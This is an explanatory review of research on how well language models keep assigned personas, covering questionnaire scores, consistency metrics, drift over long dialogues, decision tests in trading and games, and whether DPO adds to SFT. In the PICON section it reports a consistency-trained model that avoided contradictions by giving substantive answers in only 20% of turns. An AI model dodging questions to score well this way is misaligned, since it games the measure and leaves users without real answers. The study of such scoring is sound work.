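On these averages, the untrained models score almost the same as models without access to the persona would. But they can't have returned the same profile every time. Over 1,000 personas, a model that always answered 50 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.45 on ProfileAcc, and the interval for the 3-billion-parameter model is twice as wide. Its error varied more between personas than a constant answer allows, so its answers probably depended on the descriptions in some way that reduced the error for some personas and increased it for others.

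A ProfileAcc below 70 doesn't show that a model ignored its persona either. Of the 20 untrained models that Meng and Chen tested, 17 scored below 70, including Llama-3.3-70B at 64. They suggest that larger models fall back on a generic assistant manner. Low scores could also come from exaggerating the persona's traits. A model that returned only 0 or 100, and picked the correct end of the scale three times out of four, might have an average error of 20 when right and 80 when wrong. Its ProfileAcc would then be 65. This model would convey a good deal about each persona but score lower than one that conveyed nothing, because ProfileAcc favours moderate answers.

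Subtracting 50 from every percentile before computing the cosine would remove most of the inflation that comes from percentiles all being positive. Hanna's similarity would drop from 0.97 to 0.72. Correlating target and measured levels across many personas, one trait at a time, would be better still, because it would show whether personas with higher extraversion targets also score higher on extraversion.

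### Contradictions within a conversation

ProfileAcc covers only one sitting of one questionnaire. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses three scores between 0 and 1 to measure whether a persona stays consistent in conversation, with an LLM judge making each comparison.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the persona's lines that fit the persona prompt. Line-to-line consistency compares the lines with each other, without using the prompt. Each line after the first scores 1 if it is compatible with every earlier line and 0 otherwise, and the final score is the average. For question-answer consistency, a model writes diagnostic questions about the persona, with reference answers taken from the prompt. After every turn, a model answers the same questions using only the conversation so far, and the score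 is the share of answers that match the reference answers.

Suppose Hanna says, in order, "Crowds tire me", "I'd rather be in the archive", "I adore a packed room" and "I'll slip away before the room fills up". Three of her four lines fit her prompt, so her prompt-to-line score is 0.75. Her line-to-line score is 1/3, because the third line clashes with the first and the fourth clashes with the third. Returning to character lowers this score as much as leaving it did. If Hanna adored packed rooms in all four lines, she would score 0 on prompt-to-line consistency and 1 on line-to-line consistency.

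Real models also produce lines that are much more consistent with each other than with the assigned persona. When Gemma-2-2B played a student with a particular learning style, its line-to-line score was 0.93 and its prompt-to-line score was 0.51. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B scored 0.99 and 0.62.

The judge is reasonably reliable on two of the three scores. Abdulhai and colleagues asked thirty people to rate excerpts, and the judge agreed with their ratings of prompt-to-line consistency 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. On question-answer consistency in open-ended conversation, it agreed with them 50% of the time, no better than chance. The paper's text and tables give different overall averages (77% and 80%), but both are higher than the rate at which people agreed with one another.

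A model can also avoid contradicting itself by not answering the question. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) put eight groups of persona agents and 63 people through 50 turns of questioning, with follow-up questions that built on earlier answers. A model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained for consistency scored 0.96 for not contradicting itself, slightly above the human average of 0.94. But it gave a substantive answer in only 20% of turns, compared with 86% for people, and many of its replies had nothing to do with the question. *PICON* therefore combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low.

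They also found contradictions that comparing statements in pairs would miss. One agent made three statements that could not all be true: it named its spouse, later said that the person with that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of the wedding.

Kim and colleagues leave personality out of their test because an extraverted person can prefer to stay at home without contradicting themselves. This limits the use of contradiction scores for traits. Hanna can dislike crowds and still enjoy a particular party. A judge that treats this as an error will score a flatter Hanna higher, one who mentions her dislike of crowds in every line.

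### Scoring one sentence at a time

In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of a trait instead of looking for contradictions. They split a response into sentences, and GPT-4o rates each one from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. They exclude sentences that reveal nothing about the trait. The atomic accuracy of a response is the share of remaining sentences that fall in the correct third of the scale (low, neutral or high). Internal consistency is 1 minus half the standard deviation of the ratings, so it is 1 when all sentences have the same rating and 0 when they split evenly between the two extremes.

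Someone who is neither introverted nor extraverted might write two essays, one whose four sentences rate 3, 3, 3 and 3 for extraversion and another whose sentences rate 5, 1, 5 and 1. Both average 3, so scoring each essay as a whole would rate them equally good. Scoring sentence by sentence gives the first essay 1 for both accuracy and internal consistency, and the second 0 for both.

A third measure, retest consistency, compares repeated responses to the same prompt. It uses the earth mover's distance, the average amount that the ratings in one set have to shift to match the other. Each sentence's rating in the first essay would have to shift by 2 points to match the second, which is half the maximum distance of 4. Shin and colleagues rescale the distances to run from −1 to 1, so this pair scores 0.

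They tested twelve models and gave detailed results for GPT-4o. Its atomic accuracy varied by setting, from 0.73 in interviews based on questionnaire items to 0.58 in essays and 0.52 in social media posts. The interview questions contain the vocabulary of the trait, which makes it easier to stay in character. Accuracy fell furthest for the close-minded persona, from 0.79 in interviews to 0.23 in posts. Reusens and colleagues also found that models struggled to remain antagonistic or careless, and both groups suspect that models tend towards socially desirable traits.

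Moderate personas were harder still. GPT-4o's accuracy for neutral personas was 0.40 in interviews and 0.19 in posts, compared with 0.98 and 0.95 for personas with high levels of a trait. This matters for Meng and Chen's scores because a third of their targets are moderate (40 or 60). A model that can play only characters with pronounced traits will lose points on those targets even if it understands every description.

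Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o's sentence scores. Six people judged which sentence in each of 250 pairs showed more of the trait, and the rank correlation between their judgements and GPT-4o's was between 0.67 and 0.76 across the five traits. The three measures correlated with one another at only 0.44 to 0.51, so all three are worth reporting. Sentence scoring can misjudge a sentence that looks out of character alone but may make sense in context. For example, "I went up on stage" seems wrong for Hanna until the next sentence explains that nobody else knew the programme.

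### Fading over long conversations

Most persona tests end after a few exchanges. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models, including two of 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. Each model played eight fictional characters, such as Gaston and HAL 9000. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character or asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one, so they could measure the effect of length without generating a new conversation for every question.

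As the dialogues went on, the characters' knowledge, style and ability to stay in role all declined, more steeply when the user wanted practical help. Their Big Five traits, measured through interview questions, moved away from the character's known profile and towards that of the same model with no persona. The personas also became harder to distinguish from the plain model, and by the last round the number of word patterns that separated the two had fallen by 41%. The changes were smaller in larger models but occurred in all of them. The models hadn't lost the persona description, since it remained in the prompt throughout and even the longest dialogues fitted comfortably within their context windows. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's influence.

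In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found that self-reports can miss this kind of fading. They assigned personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms to seven large models, the smallest with 70 billion parameters. During an 18-turn conversation about a typical workday, each model filled in a symptom questionnaire three times, and three LLM judges who had not seen the persona rated the transcript on the matching observer scale. Both scales run from 0 to 36.

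| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The high-symptom persona described itself the same way throughout, but the judges' ratings of its symptoms fell by a fifth. Some of that drop may have causes other than a change in the persona. The conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms had less chance to appear, and the partner asked only neutral questions. Each rating also covered the whole conversation so far, and the judges may treat a long transcript differently from a short one. Agreement among the judges fell from 0.83 to 0.69 over the conversation. Five psychologists checked the judges, and the two groups' average ratings agreed almost perfectly (0.95), but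 this check used 20 single-turn accounts of a workday, not long conversations.

The two studies seem to disagree about self-description, since traits drifted in the first and self-reports held steady in the second. The first ran more than five times as long and used smaller models and free-text answers. The second used single-digit answers, which leave a model little room to drift while the persona description is still in its prompt. The longer test is more relevant to small models, and it suggests that a short questionnaire taken at the start of a conversation will overstate how well a persona lasts.

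### Whether questionnaires measure personality

The main objection to questionnaire scores is that they measure instruction-following, since a model can choose the right digit through reading comprehension alone. Meng and Chen accept that their scores may partly reflect instruction-following, as well as how reliably a model produces a usable answer.

Even the untrained 1-billion-parameter model gave unusable answers to only one or two of the 120 items on average, so fixing them all would barely change ProfileAcc.

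The results from Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues make it harder to dismiss the possibility that self-report questionnaires partly measure reading comprehension. With no persona, the models reported a fairly high level of ADHD symptoms, 14.9, although observers saw almost none. Adding the moderate persona raised the self-report by only 2 points but the observers' rating by 12. The questionnaire therefore did not detect most of the change observers saw in the models' writing, nor did it detect the later fading. The researchers point out that human self-reports and observer ratings of ADHD also differ. But people draw on memories and feelings that observers can't see, while a model can read the persona description as it answers.

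Meng and Chen's best reply is a study with human raters. Llama-3.2-3B played 30 personas in three scripted situations: a disagreement at work under a deadline, a conflict in a relationship, and a setback to deal with alone. Three raters compared pairs of dialogues, one produced with their full method and one without it, and didn't know which was which. On a 7-point scale, the method raised average trait fidelity from 4.23 to 4.84 and consistency across turns from 4.07 to 4.91. Agreement among the raters was moderate, at 0.56 to 0.61 for the individual traits. The raters judged behaviour in conversation, so a model's skill at filling in questionnaires can't explain the improvement.

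However, the study doesn't validate ProfileAcc. It compares average ratings with and without the method, but doesn't show that raters found personas with higher questionnaire scores more faithful. The gains in human ratings and ProfileAcc don't match well in size either, since the method raised the 3-billion-parameter model's ProfileAcc by less than one point. It's also unclear how much of the human-rated gain came from training. According to the paper's text, only the persona description differed between the two conditions, but its list of settings shows the trained adapter active in one of them as well.

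Testing the same trained models with several measures would help to show why scores improve. If DPO after SFT raised ProfileAcc but left sentence-level accuracy in essays and posts unchanged, the model would most likely have become better at reading descriptions and filling in questionnaires. If both rose, and the gain lasted through a hundred rounds of conversation about recipes and travel plans, better reading comprehension would be a poor explanation.

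## Decision fidelity and how it is measured

Decision fidelity is how closely a model's choices match those its persona would make. A model can describe its persona accurately and still choose much as it would without one, so a good questionnaire score is weak evidence of decision fidelity.

Decision fidelity requires more than consistent traits, because a choice also depends on the situation. Hanna might host the talk one evening because nobody else knows the programme and hand it over on another because a colleague is free, yet she is equally introverted on both. Decision fidelity also differs from task accuracy. A trader who follows the crowd should buy after the price has risen, even if that loses money.

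Decision fidelity also differs from agreement with real people's choices. People with Hanna's Big Five scores would not all give the director the same answer, so a survey of them would yield proportions rather than a single right answer. If 70% of them accepted, a model that accepted at random 70% of the time would reproduce those proportions, but on average it would match an individual's choice only 58% of the time.

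In the simplest tests, the model gets a description of a situation and chooses what the persona would do. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for role-playing models, includes two tasks about actions. In Expected Action, the model chooses an action for a given situation. In Action Justification, it gets an action and explains why the persona took it. LLM judges grade the answers. Expected Action is closer to a test of decision fidelity, because a model could convincingly explain why Hanna improvised on stage even if it would not have chosen that for her.

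### Choices the model would make anyway

A model that accepts the director's request may do so because it tends to accept requests, not because of the Hanna persona. To test this, researchers can remove the persona, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ANIMASK* with 40 short stories and drama scripts. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and had a large model play all the main characters from there, repeating this with six different models. At each of 3,846 decision points, they also ran the model with only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model sorted the actions into five levels of force: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line (by violence, threats, theft or deception). The judge also read the persona, without seeing what the character did, and named the level that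 fitted it, plus a neighbouring level if the persona clearly supported that too.

Zhang and colleagues then computed two rates. Adherence is the share of decisions that fit the persona. Efficacy is the share that fit the persona and differ in level from what the model did without it. If a model accepts the director's request when playing Hanna and would have accepted it without the persona, the choice counts towards adherence only. If a colleague is free to host, and the model hands over the job when playing Hanna but would have kept it without the persona, the choice counts towards both.

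Adherence ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the six models, but efficacy was only 0.07 to 0.18. Without the persona, the models' actions already fitted it at about three in four decision points, so an adherence of 0.8 is much less impressive than it sounds.

Efficacy is also a poor target, because changing the default choice is a mistake when that choice is right for Hanna. It is more useful to look only at decisions where the default didn't fit. In those, adding the persona led to a fitting action 54% to 68% of the time with five of the models and 36% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models also tended to be too cautious, with the character taking a milder action in 20% of cases where the persona called for crossing a line.

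### Repeated decisions with feedback

A run with the persona and a run without it can differ by chance, so *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran every condition five times. The models traded one stock over 102 days, choosing each day to buy, hold or sell. They saw the price, the news and the return on their previous decision. The personas were an overconfident trader, a loss-averse trader and one who follows the herd.

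In the main experiment, which used Apple and Tesla shares, all 24 comparisons between a persona and the no-persona baseline showed a significant change in the pattern of trades. The size of the change varied a great deal. These are the choices of Qwen3-8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters, when it traded shares in BioMarin, a biotechnology company:

| Persona | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
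| None | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| Overconfident | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Loss-averse | 0.0% | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Herding | 33.9% | 63.0% | 3.2% |

The loss-averse trader holds on almost every day, but the model also does this with no persona (first row), so this result does not show that the persona changed the model's decisions.

The overconfident trader has the opposite problem. Its description mentions a strong tendency to overtrade, and the activity measure counts every day on which the model doesn't hold. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the maximum on Tesla by buying on all 102 days in all five runs. However, each decision in this test applies for one day only, so the model got the maximum score for overtrading with the same return as buying once and keeping the shares. It was also perfectly consistent across runs because it bought regardless of market conditions.

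GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem. When it played the same overconfident trader dealing in Apple shares, its final returns ranged from −27% to +12% across five runs under identical conditions.

The herding persona's description tells the model to buy when prices are rising and sell when they are falling. With Apple shares, Qwen3-8B's trades followed the latest price movement on 64% of days with the persona and 4% without it. This looks like the best result, and it is a useful test of whether a model can follow a rule for months, but it doesn't test whether the model can work out a choice from a trait.

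Wang and colleagues also tried SFT on Qwen3-8B, using 2,202 examples labelled by a larger model. Of the 816 labels for the loss-averse trader, 813 were "hold", three were "buy" and none were "sell". The fine-tuned model chose "hold" every time. This result is expected from SFT on such data, so it is weak evidence of how well SFT could teach a persona to make decisions. Wang and colleagues didn't try DPO.

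### Whether stated traits predict choices

Zhang and colleagues interviewed their characters throughout each story to compare what a character said about itself with what it did. One character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for her traits, but when the story called for a forceful act, she backed away from it, as the model did without her persona. Across 546 character-model pairs, the rank correlation between trait score and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model.

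These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. They include only characters who had passed the interviews, which narrows the range of trait scores and pushes correlations towards zero. Efficacy is also low whenever the default choice suits the character. Isolde's case shows that a character can interview perfectly and still make an unfaithful choice, but the correlations don't show how often that happens.

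Economic games offer a firmer test because the choices have payoffs that researchers can calculate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested personas with 24 different sets of priorities, covering the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Each persona completed 15 standard preference tests and played three games, including a common-pool resource game, in which players draw on a shared stock that they can exhaust. Preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others, so the choices weren't simply erratic.

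A model can make a bad choice in such a game and still have kept its persona. Abels and colleagues score an action as its immediate benefit plus δ times the best benefit available later, where δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a persona wants the largest total catch, and can take either 5 tonnes of fish now and none next year, or 2 tonnes now and 6 next year. With δ at 0.9, waiting scores 2 + 5.4 = 7.4, so the model waits. With δ at 0.4, waiting scores only 4.4, so the model takes the 5 tonnes now. It still wants the largest total catch, but it barely looks ahead. The method therefore estimates preferences and planning together. Small models may plan poorly, and researchers who use a test that ignores planning could mistake this lack of ability for a failure to keep the persona.

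Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, moved from surveys to a practical task. GLM-5.2, a large model, played 60 personas based on real Turkish survey respondents and booked each a flight from Istanbul to Berlin. It chose the cheapest option for 48 of them. It put comfort first for 10 of the 31 high-income personas, 2 of the 27 middle-income personas and neither of the 2 low-income personas. Income had some effect, but the model's strong tendency to choose the cheapest flight outweighed it. Nobody knows what the real respondents would have booked, so it is hard to say whether 10 out of 31 is too few.

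Another of Özkan's tests shows how easily a test of decisions can go wrong when its author mispredicts what the personas will do. Özkan expected people to buy a meal more often on a long flight than on a short one, but the length of the flight appeared to make no difference with two of the three models. The long flight cost ten times as much and used up nearly the whole budget, so personas with modest incomes sensibly went without the meal. When Özkan kept the meal equally affordable on both flights, the purchase rate with Qwen3.6-35B, one of those two models, was 35 percentage points higher on the long flight.

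The gap between self-description and behaviour also appears when nobody has assigned a persona. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' self-reported Big Five scores with six traits inferred from records of 80 models working on tasks such as software engineering. The absolute correlations averaged 0.11. However, four of the six traits were inferred from word use, and software engineering gives a model few chances to show extraversion.

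### Training a preference and testing the choices

All the personas so far came from prompts, apart from Wang and colleagues' one SFT test. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether preference training changes decisions. Liu, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards "thinking" or "feeling", two opposite preferences in the Myers–Briggs personality system. Thinking stresses logic and consistency, while feeling stresses personal values and consideration for others.

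The training set had 12,159 pairs, each with a thinking response and a feeling response to the same prompt. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses produced the opposite variant. The untrained model served as the reference, and β was 1.0. At that setting, a pair's influence on training fades after a tenth of the change in log-probability that it would take at β = 0.1, so the training was probably fairly gentle.

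The table gives percentages for the thinking variant, the untrained model and the feeling variant, in that order.

| Response | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Feeling" answers on a questionnaire | 39 / 63 / 83 | 30 / 39 / 54 | 41 / 48 / 57 | 39 / 43 / 59 |
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 3 / 24 / 72 | 88 / 89 / 93 | 64 / 64 / 67 | 11 / 28 / 68 |
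| Picks the less-tested of two machines | 84 / 74 / 31 | 58 / 49 / 40 | 37 / 34 / 31 | 38 / 21 / 3 |
| Picks the riskier lottery | 51 / 54 / 70 | 68 / 71 / 75 | 76 / 75 / 75 | 47 / 49 / 70 |
| Asks for more details about a recommended film | 6 / 21 / 75 | 82 / 87 / 92 | 65 / 65 / 68 | 20 / 36 / 84 |

The thinking and feeling variants differed significantly on unclear replies and machines in all four models, and on lotteries and films in every model except Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama models changed far more than the Qwen models, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed more than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, so model family mattered more than size here.

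This is good evidence that DPO can change choices as well as wording. The trained models had no persona description in their prompts, so they couldn't have inferred the answers from one. They also lost little general ability. Of 24 accuracy scores on science, reading and mathematics questions, 22 changed by less than 1.2 percentage points.

It is much weaker evidence of decision fidelity. Valuing logic doesn't imply choosing the machine with fewer past results, and Liu and colleagues don't set out which choices a thinking or feeling person should make. Many of the changes could also be explained more simply by the feeling variant's responses becoming hesitant. It labelled more replies unclear, produced more questions and tended to choose the machine with more past results.

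The lottery result seems to contradict that, since a hesitant model shouldn't take more risks. But some of the apparent preference for risk may be a preference for the letter B. The feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B picked the option labelled B in 91% of lotteries, compared with 58% for the untrained model and 38% for the thinking variant. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar jump.

Liu and colleagues also told the trained models to adopt the opposite preference. They report that the original change in behaviour kept its direction in 102 of 138 comparisons, or 74%. But in 24 of those 102, training had not changed the response rate. Excluding them leaves 78 of 114, or 68%. Chance alone might give about half.

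The more convincing comparison is between a trained and an untrained model given the same instruction. When told to think logically, the feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 66% of the time, and the untrained model chose it 79% of the time. The training still had an effect, but a smaller one than before.

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with prompting and with no training, but not with SFT. SFT on the feeling responses alone might have changed the choices as much as DPO did.

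### DPO after SFT on a phone agent's actions

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots, was trained to plan actions on a phone for two kinds of user. One puts privacy first and might refuse a permission or log out afterwards, while the other puts convenience first and accepts the default settings. Annotators carried out 151 tasks in both roles, so for each kind of user, every task has one sequence of actions that matches their preferences and one that doesn't.

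All the trained models went through SFT, and some then went through DPO or another preference method. Lin and colleagues' method, TIPO, changes DPO in two ways. First, it ignores steps where the chosen action is "no action", a placeholder the researchers insert because the two sequences often differ in length. Second, it gives each step a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much the two actions differ in their effect on privacy. A step where both users tap the search bar gets a weight of 0 and does not affect training, while a step where one user refuses a permission and the other grants it gets a high weight.

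Compliance measures how fully the model reproduces the actions typical of the user it is serving, and non-compliance measures how fully it reproduces those typical of the other user. The last column counts the tasks on which the model clearly behaved differently for the two users. Lin and colleagues report these counts as percentages of the 27 tasks.

| Training | Compliance | Non-compliance | Tasks told apart |
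|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 83.7 | 13 |
| SFT | 36.9 | 34.7 | 16 |
| SFT, then DPO | 31.9 | 30.7 | 16 |
| SFT, then TIPO | 46.2 | 22.7 | 18 |

The untrained model scores higher than both SFT and DPO on compliance alone because it takes the convenient route for every user, which is right for half of them. The non-compliance score shows this pattern.

Adding DPO to SFT brought no clear benefit that would justify a second stage of training. Compliance fell by 5 points and non-compliance by 4, so the model took fewer of the actions that distinguish the users, both right and wrong. It told the users apart on the same number of tasks as with SFT alone. With only 27 tasks, small differences between methods mean little.

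Lin and colleagues attribute DPO's low compliance to the placeholders and to the small number of steps that matter for privacy. Their results support the second explanation more strongly. Ignoring placeholders raised DPO's compliance from 31.9 to 35.5, weighting the steps raised it to 38.9, and doing both raised it to 46.2. This is consistent with only a few tokens settling a decision like Hanna's. However, the comparison favoured TIPO because its weights and the compliance score both depend on the researchers' rules about which actions protect privacy, so TIPO was trained more directly than DPO on what the test measures.

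## Whether DPO itself causes the added gain

Suppose a developer trains a small model on good Hanna replies using SFT, then continues with DPO on pairs of good and bad replies, and Hanna's personality scores rise again. The DPO stage added the contrast between good and bad replies, but it also added more training, and perhaps new prompts and better examples, so more SFT might have raised the scores just as much.

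The argument that DPO adds something SFT can't has four premises:

1. SFT shows a model what to say and never what to avoid.
2. Rejected responses supply the missing information about the trait.
3. A model that learns to rank pairs also changes what it writes unprompted.
4. The reference model preserves what SFT taught.

None of these is safe as stated, though the first three hold in a weaker form.

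### What SFT leaves out

The first premise is false if taken literally, because SFT also lowers the probability of tokens that compete with those in its examples, such as the "Absolutely" that the backbone might use to open Hanna's reply.

A better version of the argument is that SFT can only move a model towards its examples, while DPO can move it past the chosen response, in the direction that response differs from the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting bold section headings in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's replies to new prompts.

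| Training | Bold sections per reply |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing 3 sections. DPO raised the number of sections far above the model's starting point, even though both responses in each pair had fewer sections than the model already wrote. Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and training on equal pairs had almost no effect, so the increase came from the contrast between the paired responses and not from DPO itself.

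The same thing happened with general ability, on a smaller scale. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5. This is the best evidence that a model can learn something from rejected responses that it couldn't learn by imitating the chosen ones.

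This is less encouraging for personas than for benchmarks, because a persona has a target level, whereas higher benchmark accuracy is always better. Hanna's target for extraversion is the 20th percentile, and a pair whose chosen reply is slightly quieter than its rejected one doesn't show how quiet she should be. A model that continued to the 0th percentile would have learned the contrast perfectly but missed the target by 20 points. One model overshot in a similar way with formatting, using 81 headings per reply and making nearly every word a heading.

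### What the rejected responses contribute

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β)

Here π_chosen and π_rejected are the probabilities that y appears as a chosen or a rejected response. Any feature that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses cancels out.

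Suppose 80% of the chosen Hanna replies and 20% of the rejected ones are reserved, while 90% of both are polite. Suppose too that politeness and reserve vary independently, and that the reference model is reserved half the time. The ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a reserved reply and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for an outgoing one. At β = 1, the odds of a reserved reply therefore rise from 1 to 16, a probability of 94%, while politeness stays at the reference model's rate. SFT would fit both features, making 80% of replies reserved and 90% polite.

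So rejected responses can single out the trait, as the second premise requires. They can also make the model show the trait more often than its examples do. The chosen replies were reserved only 80% of the time, but at β = 0.5 the optimal model is reserved 99.6% of the time.

In practice, however, most of the benefit seems to come from the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues took five responses to each prompt, ranked them from best to worst with a reward model, and ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose only post-training was SFT. The table gives results with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares open-ended answers, with a correction to remove the advantage of longer answers. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

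| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Varying the rejected response made a difference of 2.9 points when the chosen response was always the best one, while varying the chosen response made a difference of 10.7 points when the rejected response was always the worst one. In a further test, swapping the rejected responses to widen the gap in quality, with the chosen responses unchanged, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

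The formula suggests why. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds of text that are rare among the chosen responses, the ratio is much the same wherever the chosen responses are common, even if the two sets are very different. So once a rejected Hanna reply is clearly out of character, the model learns little more from a worse one.

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses can have almost no effect when the chosen responses are fixed and the model being trained generates fresh rejected responses as it goes. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, because the probabilities always sum to 1. If β is small, every pair has a weight near 0.5, so the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses cancel on average. This leaves roughly the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, plus a small penalty for moving away from the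 reference model. Experimental results were consistent with this. On AlpacaEval 2, this online form of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. Persona pairs are usually fixed before training starts, so the cancellation doesn't fully apply to them.

Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They built 21 datasets by pairing responses from larger and smaller Qwen models. The average quality gap within a pair strongly predicted the result, but widening it beyond about 0.55 on a 5-point scale did not help further. Improving the chosen responses helped only until they were about as good as the trained model's own. DPO with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from a 72-billion-parameter model.

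The two findings may be compatible. If a gap helps only up to a threshold, and the pairs in Pan and colleagues' swaps were already past it, widening the gap should do little. The tests also differ. In Pan and colleagues' work, the quality of the chosen responses had its largest effect on how a judge assessed open-ended answers, while Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning or code. A persona's voice is closer to the open-ended answers, so good chosen replies are probably worth the effort.

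In both studies, the rejected responses were worse overall. A persona pair can instead hold quality equal and vary only the trait, which makes the construction of the pairs more important. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) tested pair construction on the task of writing summaries supported by evidence. In one control, random pairs replaced the carefully built ones, and the rate of unsupported claims rose from 1.3% to 10.3% according to one automatic checker and from 7.4% to 10.2% according to GPT-4o.

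Another of its controls used the pairs with the largest difference in factual support, without matching them in other respects. In these pairs, the chosen summaries contained fewer claims than the rejected ones, and the trained model repeated itself more and made fewer supported claims. Likewise, if Hanna's chosen replies are always shorter than her rejected ones, DPO may teach the model to be brief when the developer wanted it to be reserved.

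Training on rejected responses alone also seems to help little. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried a method that resembles DPO without the chosen responses, and couldn't get it to work well after much tuning.

### From ranking pairs to writing replies

DPO trains a model on pairs of existing responses. The model can learn to favour the preferred response over the rejected one without changing what it writes itself. With likelihood displacement, it may end up producing a third kind of reply that resembles neither. Pan and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the pairs. In a real model, training on a pair also affects other responses, but not always in the direction the developer wants.

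Geng and colleagues' results count against this objection. In their experiment with bold headings, the model produced the headings in text it generated for new prompts. In their main test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's official preference dataset, which relies on much stronger models, gave 63.0.

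However, DPO made the model worse when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter relatives. Both responses also became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that because even the rejected responses were much better than the model's own, DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour. Persona data could have the same problem. If a very strong model writes both an in-character reply and a well-written reply for the wrong character, DPO might train a small model to avoid a reply it could learn a lot from.

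A developer therefore has to check the third premise for each dataset by scoring replies that the trained model generates. Measuring how often the model ranks new pairs correctly isn't enough to test the premise.

### What the reference model preserves

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard account of the fourth premise: developers use the SFT model as the reference so that the trained policy stays close to it. As explained earlier, though, the reference limits drift only weakly, and the model that went from 6 headings to 81 had a reference model throughout.

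DPO sometimes weakens a model's other abilities. Pan and colleagues measured how well their model followed checkable instructions. After DPO on prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, the score fell from 74.3 to 72.3 with the best chosen responses and to 66.5 with low-quality ones. With UltraFeedback prompts, it rose in every configuration, to between 75.8 and 77.4. All of these runs used the reference model, so its presence can't explain the difference.

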